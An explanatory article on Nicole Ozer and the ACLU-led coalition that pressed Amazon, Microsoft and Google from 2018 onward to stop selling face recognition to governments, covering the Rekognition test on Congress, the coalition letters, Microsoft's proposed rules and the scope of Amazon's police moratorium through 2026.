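# Nicole Ozer and the campaign to stop Microsoft, Google and Amazon selling face surveillance to governments

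## Who is Nicole Ozer, and why did she press technology companies about face surveillance?

Nicole Ozer is an American lawyer who works on privacy, surveillance and free speech. She was the founding director of the technology and civil liberties programme at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California from 2004 to 2025. Ozer was the main public voice of a coalition of more than 85 groups, led by the ACLU, that asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google in January 2019 not to supply face surveillance to governments.

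Face recognition software compares measurements of a face in an image with stored faces to verify or find a person's identity. "Face surveillance" is the campaigners' disapproving term for using face recognition to identify or track people, especially when governments do it. Their campaign began in May 2018 and focused at first on Amazon's image-analysis service, Rekognition, and the police agencies that had started to use it.

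### Ozer's career and approach

Ozer finished law school at Berkeley in 2003 and worked as an intellectual property attorney before she joined the ACLU, according to UC Law San Francisco. There she led the push for the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a state law that limits government access to digital information. She left in 2025, launched the Center for Constitutional Democracy at UC Law San Francisco, and in June 2026 became executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation. EFF's profile *Nicole Ozer* credits her with helping to develop and lead the coalition against face surveillance.

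Ozer spent much of that career on lawsuits and legislation, but throughout her writing she also made the case for pressing companies. In *Putting Online Privacy Above the Fold* (2012), she asked why Americans who told pollsters that they cared about privacy had never formed a movement over it. Her answer was partly that users cannot see what companies do with their information, and partly that people underrate long-term risks. A specific incident helps with both problems because it gives customers, reporters and regulators something definite to object to. Her case studies were Apple's handling of iPhone location data and outside apps on Facebook. She argued that advocates had used each incident to win changes from the company and build support for the next campaign.

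Ozer later called the wider method "integrated advocacy". *Integrated Advocacy* (Bernholz, Ozer and colleagues, 2020) defines this as considering every available strategy for change and combining them, at the same time or in sequence. It lists "corporate advocacy" beside litigation, legislation, organising, research and public education, and its opening example is the face surveillance coalition. Ozer co-wrote the report during a sabbatical that began in spring 2019, so it partly describes, after the fact, what she and her allies had just been doing.

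Ozer also pressed the companies because American privacy law is weak. In *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law* (2025), she argues that most of the country's privacy statutes rely on "notice and choice", in which a company discloses what it does, the user clicks to agree, and few rules limit what the company may collect. Congress has not meaningfully updated the main federal statute on government access to electronic communications since 1986. She also treats business and government as parts of one problem, and favors California's constitutional right to privacy, which voters passed in 1972, because it binds both. The sale of face recognition to police involves both, and if the law does little to stop a police force from buying it, the seller is one of the few parties able to prevent the sale.

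### How face recognition works as a cloud service

Rekognition runs on Amazon's computers. A customer's program sends an image through an application programming interface (API), a connection for passing data to an outside service, and gets the result back the same way. Police forces, shops and app developers can therefore use face recognition without building the face recognition software themselves.

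AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes four steps in comparing faces. The software finds a face in the picture, then crops the image around it and turns the head upright. Next, it converts the crop into a "face vector", a set of numbers representing the face. Finally, it compares this vector with another face's and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100. Two photographs of the same person should score high, even in different lighting, and photographs of different people should score low, though sunglasses or a poor camera can distort either score.

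The customer decides what counts as a match by setting a confidence threshold, which AWS now calls a similarity threshold, and accepting pairs that score above it. Lowering the threshold catches more genuine matches but also wrongly matches more strangers. AWS warns in *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* that even a score of 99% does not guarantee a match. If the customer doesn't set a threshold, it is 80%, which is still the default in AWS's *SearchFacesByImage* documentation.

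The same face recognition software can be used for verification or identification. Verification checks whether a face matches one claimed identity, for example by comparing an employee's face with the photograph on a badge. Identification searches for a face in a database of many people. False matches become more likely as the database grows, because the software compares the face with every one on file. If *f* is the chance that two strangers wrongly match, and the database holds *N* faces, the chance of at least one false match in a search is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, assuming the comparisons are independent.

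In a recent test that AWS cites, the laboratory iBeta used clean, well-lit photographs and a threshold of 95. In the demographic group with the worst result, it found about 1.2 false matches per million comparisons of different people. That risk is tiny when verifying one person's identity, but in a search of 300,000 mugshots, the same rate gives roughly a 30% chance of at least one false match. Grainy camera footage would presumably raise that chance.

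The sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, used Amazon's Rekognition to build a database of 300,000 mugshots. Route Fifty (2017) reported that Chris Adzima, an analyst there, had been looking for a faster and less expensive way to identify suspects. Until then, officers had released pictures to the media or passed them among detectives. *Washington County Sheriff's Office using Amazon facial recognition to ID suspects*, published by Biometric Update, says that the mugshots went back to 2001 and took about three days to index. Biometric Update gives the setup charge as $400 in one account and $700 in another, followed by $6 or $7 a month. Other police departments already had face recognition from specialist vendors, though not necessarily as easily or as cheaply, and at Amazon's prices an ordinary county force could afford it.

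### The May 2018 disclosures and the first letter

The ACLU learned the details through a six-month investigation, in which its affiliates in three states used public records requests to obtain emails and other documents from government agencies. It published the results on 22 May 2018. Ozer and her ACLU colleague Matt Cagle wrote the analysis, *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology* (2018).

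They found that Amazon had actively helped police use Rekognition, not just sold them a general-purpose product. Washington County and the city of Orlando, Florida, both became customers in 2017. Amazon promised Orlando free consulting to build a trial system, and said that Rekognition was searching live footage from cameras around the city for "people of interest". It helped Washington County with technical problems, asked for ideas about new features for governments, and offered to introduce the county to a maker of police body cameras. The county signed a non-disclosure agreement with Amazon and later cited it as a reason to withhold records from the ACLU.

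The ACLU had also asked both places for records of public discussion beforehand and of rules on how officers could use the system. Neither identified any. One Washington County employee had warned in an email that the ACLU might regard the project as "the government getting in bed with big data". Police agencies in California and Arizona had contacted the county to ask about Rekognition.

On the day of the disclosures, a first coalition wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. The letter, which ACLU of Northern California (2018) published in full, was signed by the ACLU, several of its affiliates and 35 outside organisations, including Human Rights Watch, Color of Change and EFF, which Ozer now leads. The groups asked Amazon to "take Rekognition off the table for governments", not to make it more accurate or give police better instructions. Their main objection was that governments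 could use Rekognition, when it worked, to follow immigrants, pick protesters out of body camera footage, and keep watch on neighbourhoods that police already watched heavily.

Nicole Ozer spoke for the ACLU in California. "Rekognition marketing materials read like a user manual for authoritarian surveillance," she said in ACLU of Northern California's *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*. She argued for stopping sales early because nobody could undo the harm once a government had used such a system against the public.

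The next steps followed the pattern of her 2012 article, in which one incident gives several audiences a reason to act at once. On 18 June 2018 the ACLU's Washington State affiliate took more than 150,000 petition signatures and a letter from nearly 70 organisations to Amazon's headquarters in Seattle. Nineteen investor groups wrote to Bezos the same day about the risk to the company's share price. In a statement printed with the ACLU's *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (2018), Ozer argued that Amazon, which described itself as a "customer-centric company" opposed to secret government surveillance, should stop selling governments the means to carry it out.

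### The July 2018 test

Until then, the argument had been more about power than accuracy. The ACLU of Northern California then ran its own test, and Jacob Snow, another of its lawyers, presented the results on 26 July in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018). The ACLU built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and searched it for matches to public photographs of every sitting member of the House and Senate. It used Rekognition's default confidence threshold of 80%. The test cost $12.33.

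Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots of other people. The members came from both parties and included John Lewis, the Georgia congressman and civil rights leader. An independent expert verified the results.

The software falsely matched 28 of the 535 voting members of Congress, or 5.2% of searches. Those searches involved about 13.4 million comparisons of one face with another, so the error rate per comparison was about two in a million. The rate per comparison applies to verification, which checks a face against one photograph, and the rate per search applies to identification, which checks it against many. At the same rate per comparison, with similar photographs, a search of Washington County's 300,000 mugshots for someone who was not among them would produce a false match nearly half the time.

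Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. Based on these rounded figures, a member of colour was roughly two to three times as likely as a white member to be falsely matched, though this estimate rests on only 28 cases. The test could not distinguish a weakness in the software from the effect of the database's make-up. If a group is over-represented among arrest photographs, its members are more likely to resemble someone in the database. The effect on the person matched would be the same either way, and police databases also consist of arrest photographs.

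Amazon objected to the 80% threshold. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reported a spokesperson's statement that 80% was acceptable for "hot dogs, chairs, animals" and some social media uses, but that the company guided police to set at least 95%. A day after the test, Matt Wood of AWS wrote in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) that police should use a threshold of at least 99% and treat a match as one input among others. GeekWire reported that Amazon had repeated the test at 99% against 850,000 faces and found no misidentifications.

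At the ACLU's error rate, a search on the scale of the rerun would have produced hundreds of false matches, so the threshold must have mattered a great deal, even allowing for the different database. But the rerun counted only false matches, not how many genuine suspects police would miss at 99%, and a force might prefer a lower setting to miss fewer of them.

Snow replied in an ACLU statement that 80% was Amazon's default and that the company made no effort to ask customers what they were using Rekognition for. Amazon's website showed 80% in an example of verifying people by their faces. The ACLU of Northern California added that Amazon and Washington County had used 85% in a 2017 blog post about finding people in arrest photographs.

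Later evidence supported the ACLU's account of how police used the product. *About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reported, citing Gizmodo, that Washington County had no minimum threshold. The county's system returned the five most likely faces, however low their scores. Amazon had helped design this arrangement, and an AWS executive defended it by saying that people reviewed every lead.

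Snow also argued that "changing the matching threshold doesn't change the danger," even if every officer used 99%, and that it might make things worse. A system that seldom errs is a better tool for following protesters. The test won the campaign attention in Congress, where five of the falsely matched members wrote to Bezos. But it also let Amazon respond with advice about settings when the campaign had demanded that it stop selling the technology to governments.

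### Protests by employees

By then some of the pressure came from the companies' own employees. On 21 June 2018 Amazon employees wrote to Bezos asking the company to stop selling Rekognition to police, saying they "refuse to contribute to tools that violate human rights", according to the ACLU of Northern California. Employees at Google and Microsoft objected to other government contracts. Thousands at Google signed a letter that spring against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In June more than a hundred at Microsoft called on the company to end its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations.

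## What did the January 2019 letters ask, and how did Amazon respond?

The coalition wrote to Amazon, Microsoft and Google on 15 January 2019, but did not ask them for the same thing. In the letter of May 2018, which Human Rights Watch (2018) also published, campaigners had already told Amazon to stop "powering a government surveillance infrastructure". In the new letter, which the ACLU (2019) put online, they called on Amazon to "stop providing its face surveillance product, Rekognition, to the government". They cited what had come out since May 2018: Amazon had discussed Rekognition with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the FBI was trying it out, and more than 400 Amazon employees had objected to building such products. Amazon had also refused to give Congress even basic information about its government customers.

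In its letter to Microsoft (ACLU, 2019), the coalition asked the company to promise not to supply governments with Face API, Microsoft's cloud service for face recognition. The groups argued that nobody could meaningfully debate ethical uses of the technology while it was already spreading through government agencies.

The coalition asked more of Google than of Amazon or Microsoft. In the letter on the ACLU (2019) website, it sought a full commitment to "not releasing a facial recognition product that could be used by governments". Amazon and Microsoft could have met their requests by refusing to sell to governments while still selling to shops, banks and app developers. But a police force or its contractor can open a cloud account much as a shop can, so governments could use almost any general-purpose face recognition API, meaning one that lets customers search for whatever faces they choose.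 Read literally, the request to Google would have kept such a service from private customers too. Presumably the coalition asked Google for more because Google had less to give up, having announced a month earlier that it would not sell face recognition for the time being.

Summaries of the letters soon left out these differences. The ACLU of Northern California's press release reduced all three letters to a demand not to sell face surveillance technology to the government. *Coalition Pressures Amazon, Microsoft, and Google* (Abril, 2019) described the groups as opposing sales to the government "for surveillance", a limit that appears in none of the requests.

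Only organisations signed the letters, so Ozer's name is on none of them. The signatories included Muslim and immigrant groups and an investment firm, Harrington Investments. Five were the ACLU and its affiliates. The press release put the total at "over 85", but the list below it has about 90 names. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Letter from Top A.I. Experts* later gave the figure as 90. Counts for the May 2018 letter vary more. The ACLU (2021) wrote that "nearly 100" organisations appealed to Amazon in 2018, perhaps adding the signatories of the June letter to the much smaller number who signed in May.

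### The argument for stopping all government use

The coalition made the same case to all three companies in almost the same words. It argued that face surveillance would give governments unprecedented power to track people's movements, activities and contacts, and to single out immigrants, religious minorities and people of colour. Systems built on the technology would worsen the bias that already harms heavily policed communities. People would have to fear being watched when they went to a protest, gathered outside a place of worship or went about their lives. The groups concluded that the dangers "can only be fully addressed by stopping its use by governments".

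None of this depends on the software making mistakes, and the coalition did not mention the July 2018 test in any of the letters.

The weak point is the word "only". The law can restrain some dangerous government powers, as warrants restrain searches of homes. The coalition partly answered this in the letter to Microsoft, arguing that reducing bias, notifying consumers and requiring a court order to track an individual would not stop a government from building a system that monitored everyone. That is a good reply to those safeguards, but a stricter law could ban searches of live camera footage and still let police, with a warrant, search for the face in a single photograph. To reject such a law as well, the coalition had to assume that governments would break or outgrow whatever limits they accepted.

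"Companies can't continue to pretend that the 'break then fix' approach works," Ozer said in a press release from the ACLU of Northern California that day. She said history had taught that the government would exploit technologies like face surveillance to target communities of colour, religious minorities and immigrants. "We are at a crossroads with face surveillance," she said, and the companies' choices would determine whether the next generation had to fear being tracked.

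Ozer used "break then fix" to describe the habit of releasing a product and dealing with the damage later. That approach works much better for an ordinary software bug, which an update can remove, than for a government's record of who attended a march. Her appeal to history suggests that misuse is likely, though it does not prove that every possible limit would fail. Washington County's example helped her case because the sheriff's office had started using Rekognition without identifying any rules for its officers.

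The coalition, rather than Ozer herself, wrote that day that Microsoft's safeguards were "wholly inadequate". Shankar Narayan of the ACLU of Washington also described meetings in 2018 at which groups representing Muslims, African-Americans, immigrants and incarcerated Japanese-Americans had told Amazon and Microsoft what targeted surveillance had done to their communities.

The letters asked Amazon and Microsoft to withhold whole products from governments, with no exceptions, which also ruled out uses that look harmless. A public hospital could not have used Face API to check an employee's face against a badge, and a city museum could not have used Rekognition to sort photographs of buildings, even if no faces appeared in them. Police could not have used either product to look for a missing child.

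A ban on government customers is easier to enforce than a ban on certain purposes, because one service does all these things and a seller can usually find out who a customer is more easily than what the customer is doing. That might justify such a blunt rule, even though some useful applications would be lost. But the coalition did not weigh those losses in the letters, and its argument about tracking does not show that checking a badge is dangerous.

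The three companies could not end government use of face recognition by themselves, since police could buy it from specialist vendors. The ACLU was pursuing legal bans alongside the letters, and by June 2020 San Francisco, Oakland and Cambridge, Massachusetts, among others, had banned their own agencies from using the technology.

### Amazon's answers before June 2020

In its letter to Amazon, the coalition criticised Bezos's suggestion that society would develop an "immune response" to harmful technology, and called waiting for one "wholly irresponsible". Bezos had used the phrase on 15 October 2018, at a conference for *Wired* magazine's 25th birthday. According to Quartz's *Wired has always embraced the future*, he was answering a question about social media and tribalism. In Business Insider India's fuller account, he compared new technology with books, which people had also used to spread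 evil ideas, and said that society's response comes "eventually".

The coalition took a remark Bezos had made about social media and applied it to face recognition. This was partly fair, because he spoke of new technology in general. Quartz reported that he also said "the last thing we ever want to do is stop progress of new ...". Amazon was still selling Rekognition to governments at the time.

When Abril reported on the January letters, Amazon cited its rerun of the July 2018 test. The rerun did not address the coalition's objection to tracking people even when the technology identifies them accurately.

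Amazon set out a fuller position in February 2019. In AWS's *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*, Michael Punke, its head of global public policy, proposed five guidelines for lawmakers:

- Users of face recognition should obey existing law, including civil rights law.
- A person should review any match before police act on it in a way that might violate someone's rights.
- Police identifying people should use the recommended 99% confidence threshold.
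- Police should publish regular reports on how they use the technology.
- Public and commercial premises should display notices where they combine cameras with face recognition.

These proposals would have dealt with some problems, especially secrecy and reliance on weak matches. But a police force could have followed all five and still used Rekognition to identify people at a demonstration, as long as it broke no existing law. Punke rejected stopping sales: "New technology should not be banned or condemned because of its potential misuse." He also wrote that Amazon had received no reports of police misuse in more than two years. This is weak evidence because, by Snow's account, Amazon made no effort to find out what its customers were doing.

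At Amazon's 2019 annual meeting, investors voted down a resolution asking the board to prohibit sales of face recognition to government agencies unless a board review concluded that the technology posed no civil and human rights risk. The resolution was similar to the coalition's request but milder, because a favourable review would have let sales continue.

Amazon's executives kept calling for regulation while the company kept selling to police. In June 2019 Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, said that he welcomed federal legislation against misuse (Hellmann, *Amazon speaks out in favor of regulating facial-recognition technology*, 2019). That September Bezos said that Amazon's policy team was drafting its own rules, which the company hoped federal lawmakers would adopt (Engadget, *Amazon wants to write the rules regulating facial recognition tech*, 2019). Gizmodo Australia quoted him as saying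 that face recognition had "really positive uses, so you don't want to put the brakes on it". In an interview with PBS Frontline before the moratorium, Jassy defended sales to police and was open to selling to foreign governments too.

### The moratorium and Ozer's reply

On 10 June 2020 Amazon announced "a one-year moratorium on police use" of its face recognition technology. Amazon hoped the year would give Congress time to pass "appropriate rules". It would still let organisations such as Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics use Rekognition to help rescue trafficking victims and reunite missing children with their families.

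Amazon's decision to stop supplying police for a year was the biggest concession the campaign had won from the company, but it fell well short of the January 2019 request. The coalition had asked Amazon to stop supplying governments indefinitely. Amazon did not mention immigration authorities or other government agencies.

Ozer replied the same day. "It took two years for Amazon to get to this point," she said in a statement from the ACLU (2020). She said the ACLU was glad the company was finally recognising the dangers to Black and Brown communities, but that the threat would not disappear in a year. She wanted a "blanket moratorium" on law enforcement use until the dangers could be fully addressed, and wanted Amazon to press Congress and state legislatures for the same. She called on Amazon to stop selling surveillance systems like Ring, its doorbell and security cameras, which she said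 fuelled the over-policing of communities of colour.

Ozer's demand for a moratorium was narrower than the coalition's earlier request because it covered only law enforcement, not all of government, and would last only until a condition was met. But her request that Amazon lobby for the same restriction on everyone was new, and it addressed the problem that police could buy from another company. Ozer ended by urging Microsoft and others to join IBM, Google and Amazon in "moving towards the right side of history".

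Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely on 18 May 2021, three weeks before it was due to expire. Congress had passed no law, and a spokesperson declined to elaborate, Biometric Update reported. This time Nathan Freed Wessler, not Ozer, responded for the ACLU. He welcomed the extension and called on the Biden administration and legislatures to end police use altogether, "regardless which company is selling it".

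### What caused the June 2020 decisions?

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and protests against police violence spread across the country. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition, Amazon announced its moratorium on 10 June, and Microsoft made its own pledge about police sales the next day. The protests probably contributed to all three decisions, which came within four days. CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year* linked Amazon's decision to the protests and noted that Jassy had defended police use as recently as February.

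Amazon also seems to have been preparing to keep its police customers. It told shareholders in its 2022 proxy statement that in early 2020, before the moratorium, AWS had extensively reviewed its legal terms for police use and consulted police customers and civil society groups. The review covered disclosures and practices that Amazon would require of police. Amazon would have had little reason to write such rules if it planned to stop selling to police, although pressure from campaigners may well have prompted the review.

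Even people in the campaign gave the protests much of the credit. Crockford and Takei, who both worked on the issue at the ACLU, wrote that Amazon and Microsoft had "rebuffed our demand" and continued business as usual until Floyd's murder. They also stressed the years of earlier work, including Joy Buolamwini's research on racial and gender bias in face recognition, a December 2019 federal study that supported it, and the first city bans. Isedua Oribhabor of Access Now, which signed the letters, emphasized that work more. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, Oribhabor said the move, "as sudden as it appears", followed years of pressure from civil society and investors.

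Most likely, the protests made Amazon act when it did, and the campaign did much to shape what it gave up. Companies could show support for the protesters in many ways, such as donations and public statements, but the ACLU and its allies had spent two years making Rekognition Amazon's best-known connection to American policing and had called for a specific remedy. That remedy may also have cost Amazon little, since police accounts as small as Washington County's can't have brought in much, though Amazon had hoped to develop the market. How Amazon's executives weighed these factors is unknown, since Amazon mentioned neither Floyd nor the campaign in its announcement and gave Congress's apparent readiness to regulate as the reason for the timing.

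### What the moratorium covers in 2026

The moratorium still stands. AWS states in its service terms of 11 May 2026 that the moratorium applies to the use of Rekognition's face comparison feature "by police departments in connection with criminal investigations". Police may still use the feature to help identify or find missing persons.

Each part of that wording narrows Amazon's public promise of June 2020, which referred simply to "police use". Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* examined archived copies of the terms. A copy from 24 June 2020 did not mention the moratorium, and the words about criminal investigations first appeared on 26 June, sixteen days after the announcement. Amazon may therefore have been writing its policy down for the first time rather than narrowing an earlier clause.

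Federal agencies appear to fall outside the moratorium. In the same terms, AWS sets conditions for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations, and defines such an agency as a government body mainly concerned with criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before the agency takes action that could affect someone's civil liberties. The agency must tell the public how it uses face recognition, and it may not keep a specific person under sustained surveillance without independent review, except in an emergency. These conditions would have little purpose if the moratorium already barred every such agency. AWS doesn't define "police departments" in this part of the terms, but the natural reading is that the phrase means something narrower than "Law Enforcement Agency", and that a body like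 the FBI may use the feature if it follows the rules.

The known federal projects do not settle whether Amazon has kept its moratorium. In January 2024 FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* revealed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition on images and videos. The Justice Department described a search for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information", but neither it nor Amazon would clarify whether the FBI had access to face recognition. Amazon told Computer Weekly that nothing in the disclosure indicated a breach of the moratorium, and that any suggestion it had relaxed the moratorium was false. Rekognition can detect objects without comparing faces, so the project alone does not prove Amazon wrong.

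In a newer case that plainly involves faces, the US Marshals Service, which holds federal prisoners, is considering Rekognition for its prisoner records, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. To catch duplicates, the system would index the faces already on file and search each new entry against them, which is identification rather than verification. The Justice Department classed the project as "high-impact" but left the entries on managing its risks blank. AWS did not comment when FedScoop asked whether the moratorium applied. It probably does not apply under the wording of the terms, because the Marshals Service is a federal agency and the stated purpose is record-keeping. The coalition's January 2019 request would have ruled out the project.

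Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, has alleged in a British legal case that the company broke the moratorium by selling Rekognition's face recognition to police in the UK. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reported that Amazon denies letting police use the face comparison feature.

On 30 April 2026 Amazon closed Rekognition's streaming video feature to new customers, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*. Searching live camera footage had alarmed campaigners more than anything else about Orlando's trial. But recent users of the feature keep their access, and AWS directs everyone else to documentation on running individual frames from a video stream through its image service, so live searches are less convenient but still possible.

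Congress has still not passed the rules that Amazon said it was waiting for in 2020. Kimery (2026) reports in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that in September 2026 lawmakers revived a bill requiring federal agencies to get explicit authorisation from Congress before using biometric surveillance. The bill would restrict the agencies that Amazon's moratorium appears to leave free to use Rekognition.

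## Why did Microsoft's call for regulation not satisfy the coalition?

Microsoft largely agreed with the coalition about the danger. Its president, Brad Smith, warned in 2018 that governments could use face recognition to follow "everyone everywhere", and he urged lawmakers to act. But he wanted Microsoft to keep selling to governments in the meantime. The surveillance law he proposed would also have limited the tracking of specific individuals while leaving police free to scan whole crowds.

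### Smith's case for regulation

Smith set out his position on 13 July 2018, in Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018). Microsoft was being criticised at the time for its contract with ICE. A company marketing post saying that the agency might use face recognition had spread on social media in June, during the outcry over the separation of immigrant children from their families. Smith wrote that the contract covered email, calendars and document management, and did not involve face recognition. He then discussed who should decide how governments use the technology.

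He argued that companies should answer to elected governments, and that it made less sense for unelected companies to set limits on a government. He also argued that a law would outlast any one administration, whereas an agency that did something objectionable might later do something laudable.

He also argued that if one company stopped selling, or even several did, governments could buy from the rest. He asked Congress to set up a bipartisan expert commission to work out the rules.

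By December, Smith thought the time for study was over. On 6 December he gave a speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *Facial Recognition* (2018). He called for a "regulatory floor" that every company would have to meet. Without one, he said, companies would have to choose between acting responsibly and gaining market share. Microsoft had already turned down deals it thought would put people's rights at risk, and he didn't want careless rivals to win the market as a result.

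Smith was right that governments could buy face recognition from other companies. He told the Brookings audience that 45 companies had entered the latest federal test of face recognition algorithms. That is a good reason to want a law, but a weaker reason for Microsoft to keep selling until there was one. Microsoft had already turned down some deals, which it had no reason to do if refusing a sale achieved nothing.

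The ACLU wanted legislation too. Neema Singh Guliani, its legislative counsel, answered the July post in a statement on the ACLU of Northern California website. She agreed that police use needed a full debate, but asked Congress for a moratorium and asked companies to stop selling to governments. Smith wanted to leave the decision to elected representatives, and her position fits that principle at least as well as his own did. A company that declines a sale does not regulate the government, which can still buy elsewhere or build its own system. And neither Orlando nor Washington County identified any public discussion held before it started using Rekognition, so elected representatives had not clearly made the decision there.

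### The proposed laws and the six principles

Smith published his proposals in Microsoft's *Facial recognition* on the day of the speech. He listed the laws he wanted and six principles that Microsoft would follow without waiting for legislation. The two lists largely overlap.

| Principle | Law that Smith proposed | What Microsoft promised |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Sellers must let independent testers check their services for accuracy and unfair bias | To work towards technology that treats all people fairly |
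| Transparency | Sellers must explain what their services can and cannot do | To document and explain the same things |
| Accountability | Trained people must review results before decisions with serious consequences | To encourage and help customers to keep an appropriate level of human control |
| Non-discrimination | Users of face recognition must obey existing discrimination law | To prohibit unlawful discrimination in its terms of service |
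| Notice and consent | Businesses must display a clear notice, and people who then enter count as consenting | To encourage private customers to give notice and obtain consent |
| Lawful surveillance | Police need a court order, or an emergency, for ongoing surveillance of specified individuals in public | To advocate for safeguards, and not to deploy the technology where it believes that democratic freedoms would be at risk |

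Microsoft aimed to put the principles into practice by the end of March 2019. Biometric Update noted that the principles did not specifically bar sales to governments, but Smith told Bloomberg that they would restrict some uses. The most important promise, in the last row, depended on what Microsoft believed about each case, so an unelected company would judge which government uses endangered freedom. Smith had objected to this arrangement in July.

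The ACLU of Washington gave the fullest reply five days after the speech, in *The best way to prevent a surveillance state is not to build* (2018). On consent, the group pointed out that a notice gives no real choice to someone with limited mobility if the only grocery store nearby scans faces. Ozer later made a similar criticism of "notice and choice" across American privacy law.

The group argued that better testing for bias would miss the main problem. Police would still direct an accurate system at the neighbourhoods they already watched most, using data from a criminal justice system that treats groups unequally. The group also rejected what it saw as Smith's assumption that the technology would spread whatever anyone did, and said the public first had to decide "whether we want it at all".

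### What the court-order rule would have allowed

The sharpest disagreement was over surveillance. Smith would have required a court order, or an emergency, for "ongoing surveillance of specified individuals", and he explained in his speech that "ongoing" meant following someone around. Under that rule, a city could connect its street cameras to a database of 300,000 mugshots and use software to compare every passer-by with the faces on file. It would not need a court order, because it would be checking each face as it passed a camera, not following a specified person.

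Now suppose that the city saves every match with the time and place. Within months it would have a partial record of where thousands of people had been. Police might then need a court order to trace one person's movements, although Smith did not say whether his rule applied to old records. Either way, the city would already have collected the information.

The city could also list everyone in its database who had come to a protest, since that requires identifying each person only once. In July, Smith had given "a database of everyone who attended a political rally" as an example of a worrying use, but the law he proposed in December would not clearly have prevented it.

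Smith's example of an emergency has the same gap. Someone dangerous enters a stadium, the police realise who it is, and they have no time to find a judge before they start following that person. If face recognition is how they find out, the software must have been checking everyone at the gate, and Smith's rule would apply only after it had identified someone.

The coalition had this gap in mind when it called his safeguards "wholly inadequate" in its January 2019 letter, which Human Rights Watch (2019) also published. The ACLU of Washington had already made the same point in December, and named Orlando as a city that seemed to be considering such a system. The ACLU also distrusted the emergency exception, and claimed that police had often ignored similar limits after the 11 September 2001 attacks. It gave no specific cases, so this part of its critique is harder to assess.

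Smith took his rule partly from *Carpenter v. United States*, a June 2018 Supreme Court decision that requires police to get a warrant for records of where a mobile phone has been. He argued that faces deserve as much protection as phones, and the ACLU of Washington agreed. But phone companies collect location records while running their networks, and the warrant controls when police may see them. With street cameras, the government would collect the records itself. A rule about following one person does not settle whether the government may collect everyone's movements.

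Smith could reply that he was offering a first step. He told the Brookings audience that his proposal was not the only law that would be needed, and that lawmakers should begin with modest measures and learn from them. That approach is sensible for many products, but it fits less well with his warning that face recognition would be much harder to control once it had spread. His first step left out the kind of surveillance that would spread furthest.

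### Should the debate come before the sales?

The coalition told Microsoft that it must ensure "a meaningful debate about face surveillance before it is in the hands of government". By then, the ACLU of Washington had found through public records requests that dozens of police agencies in its state already had access to some form of the technology.

Smith thought society would learn more by using face recognition under some rules than by waiting. He later argued against a proposed European ban on similar grounds, saying that the only way to improve technology "is to use it", according to ITPro's *Microsoft disagrees with EU facial-recognition ban*. He preferred to address particular problems with "a scalpel instead of a meat cleaver".

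Using a face surveillance system does reveal errors that engineers can then correct, but it helps much less in deciding whether a city should be able to identify everyone on its streets. A police force that has come to rely on a system will also lobby to keep it. However, the coalition did not say how long the debate should last or what would end it. A company that decided in 2019 to wait for a general federal law on face surveillance would still be waiting, because Congress has not passed one.

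Ozer's own statements about Microsoft were brief. On 13 December 2018, a week after Smith's speech, Google said it would not sell a face recognition surveillance product until it had dealt with the dangers. In a comment published by the ACLU (2018), Ozer contrasted Google with "other companies doubling down" on supplying police and ICE, and renewed the call on Amazon and Microsoft "to not provide dangerous face surveillance to the government". She did not discuss Smith's proposals. The detailed criticism came from the ACLU of Washington. Ozer aimed her January remark about "break then fix" at all three companies.

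### The "cruel" reply and the sales that Microsoft refused

Smith answered the coalition in a February 2019 interview with Business Insider. He said a ban on all government use "risks being cruel in its humanitarian effect", according to Neowin's *Microsoft President says it's “cruel” to not give governments facial recognition tech*. He cited the National Human Genome Research Institute, a US government body, which had used the technology to help diagnose DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disease that can be hard to recognise in African, Asian and Latin American patients. He also said it had helped to find 5,000 missing children in India.

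The medical example is a fair objection to the letter, which made no exception for government doctors. Software that checks a patient's face for signs of a disease does not need to identify the patient, so the coalition's argument about tracking does not apply to it.

The example from India is weaker. In December Smith had written that police in New Delhi identified almost 3,000 missing children during a four-day trial. But the Delhi High Court later heard that the city police's face recognition software had "not helped in cracking any missing children case", India TV reported. More than 5,000 children who had disappeared over three years were still missing, and the judges called the software's failure "most unacceptable". The two accounts may concern different systems or periods, and identifying a child in a photograph does not always lead to the child's return. Still, the court's account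 makes the trial poor evidence of how many children a ban would harm.

Even if both examples were sound, they would not justify selling to police for ordinary investigations. Microsoft could have supplied the technology to hospitals and for searches for missing children, and refused all other sales. Smith argued against the broadest version of the request but did not say why this narrower version would be wrong.

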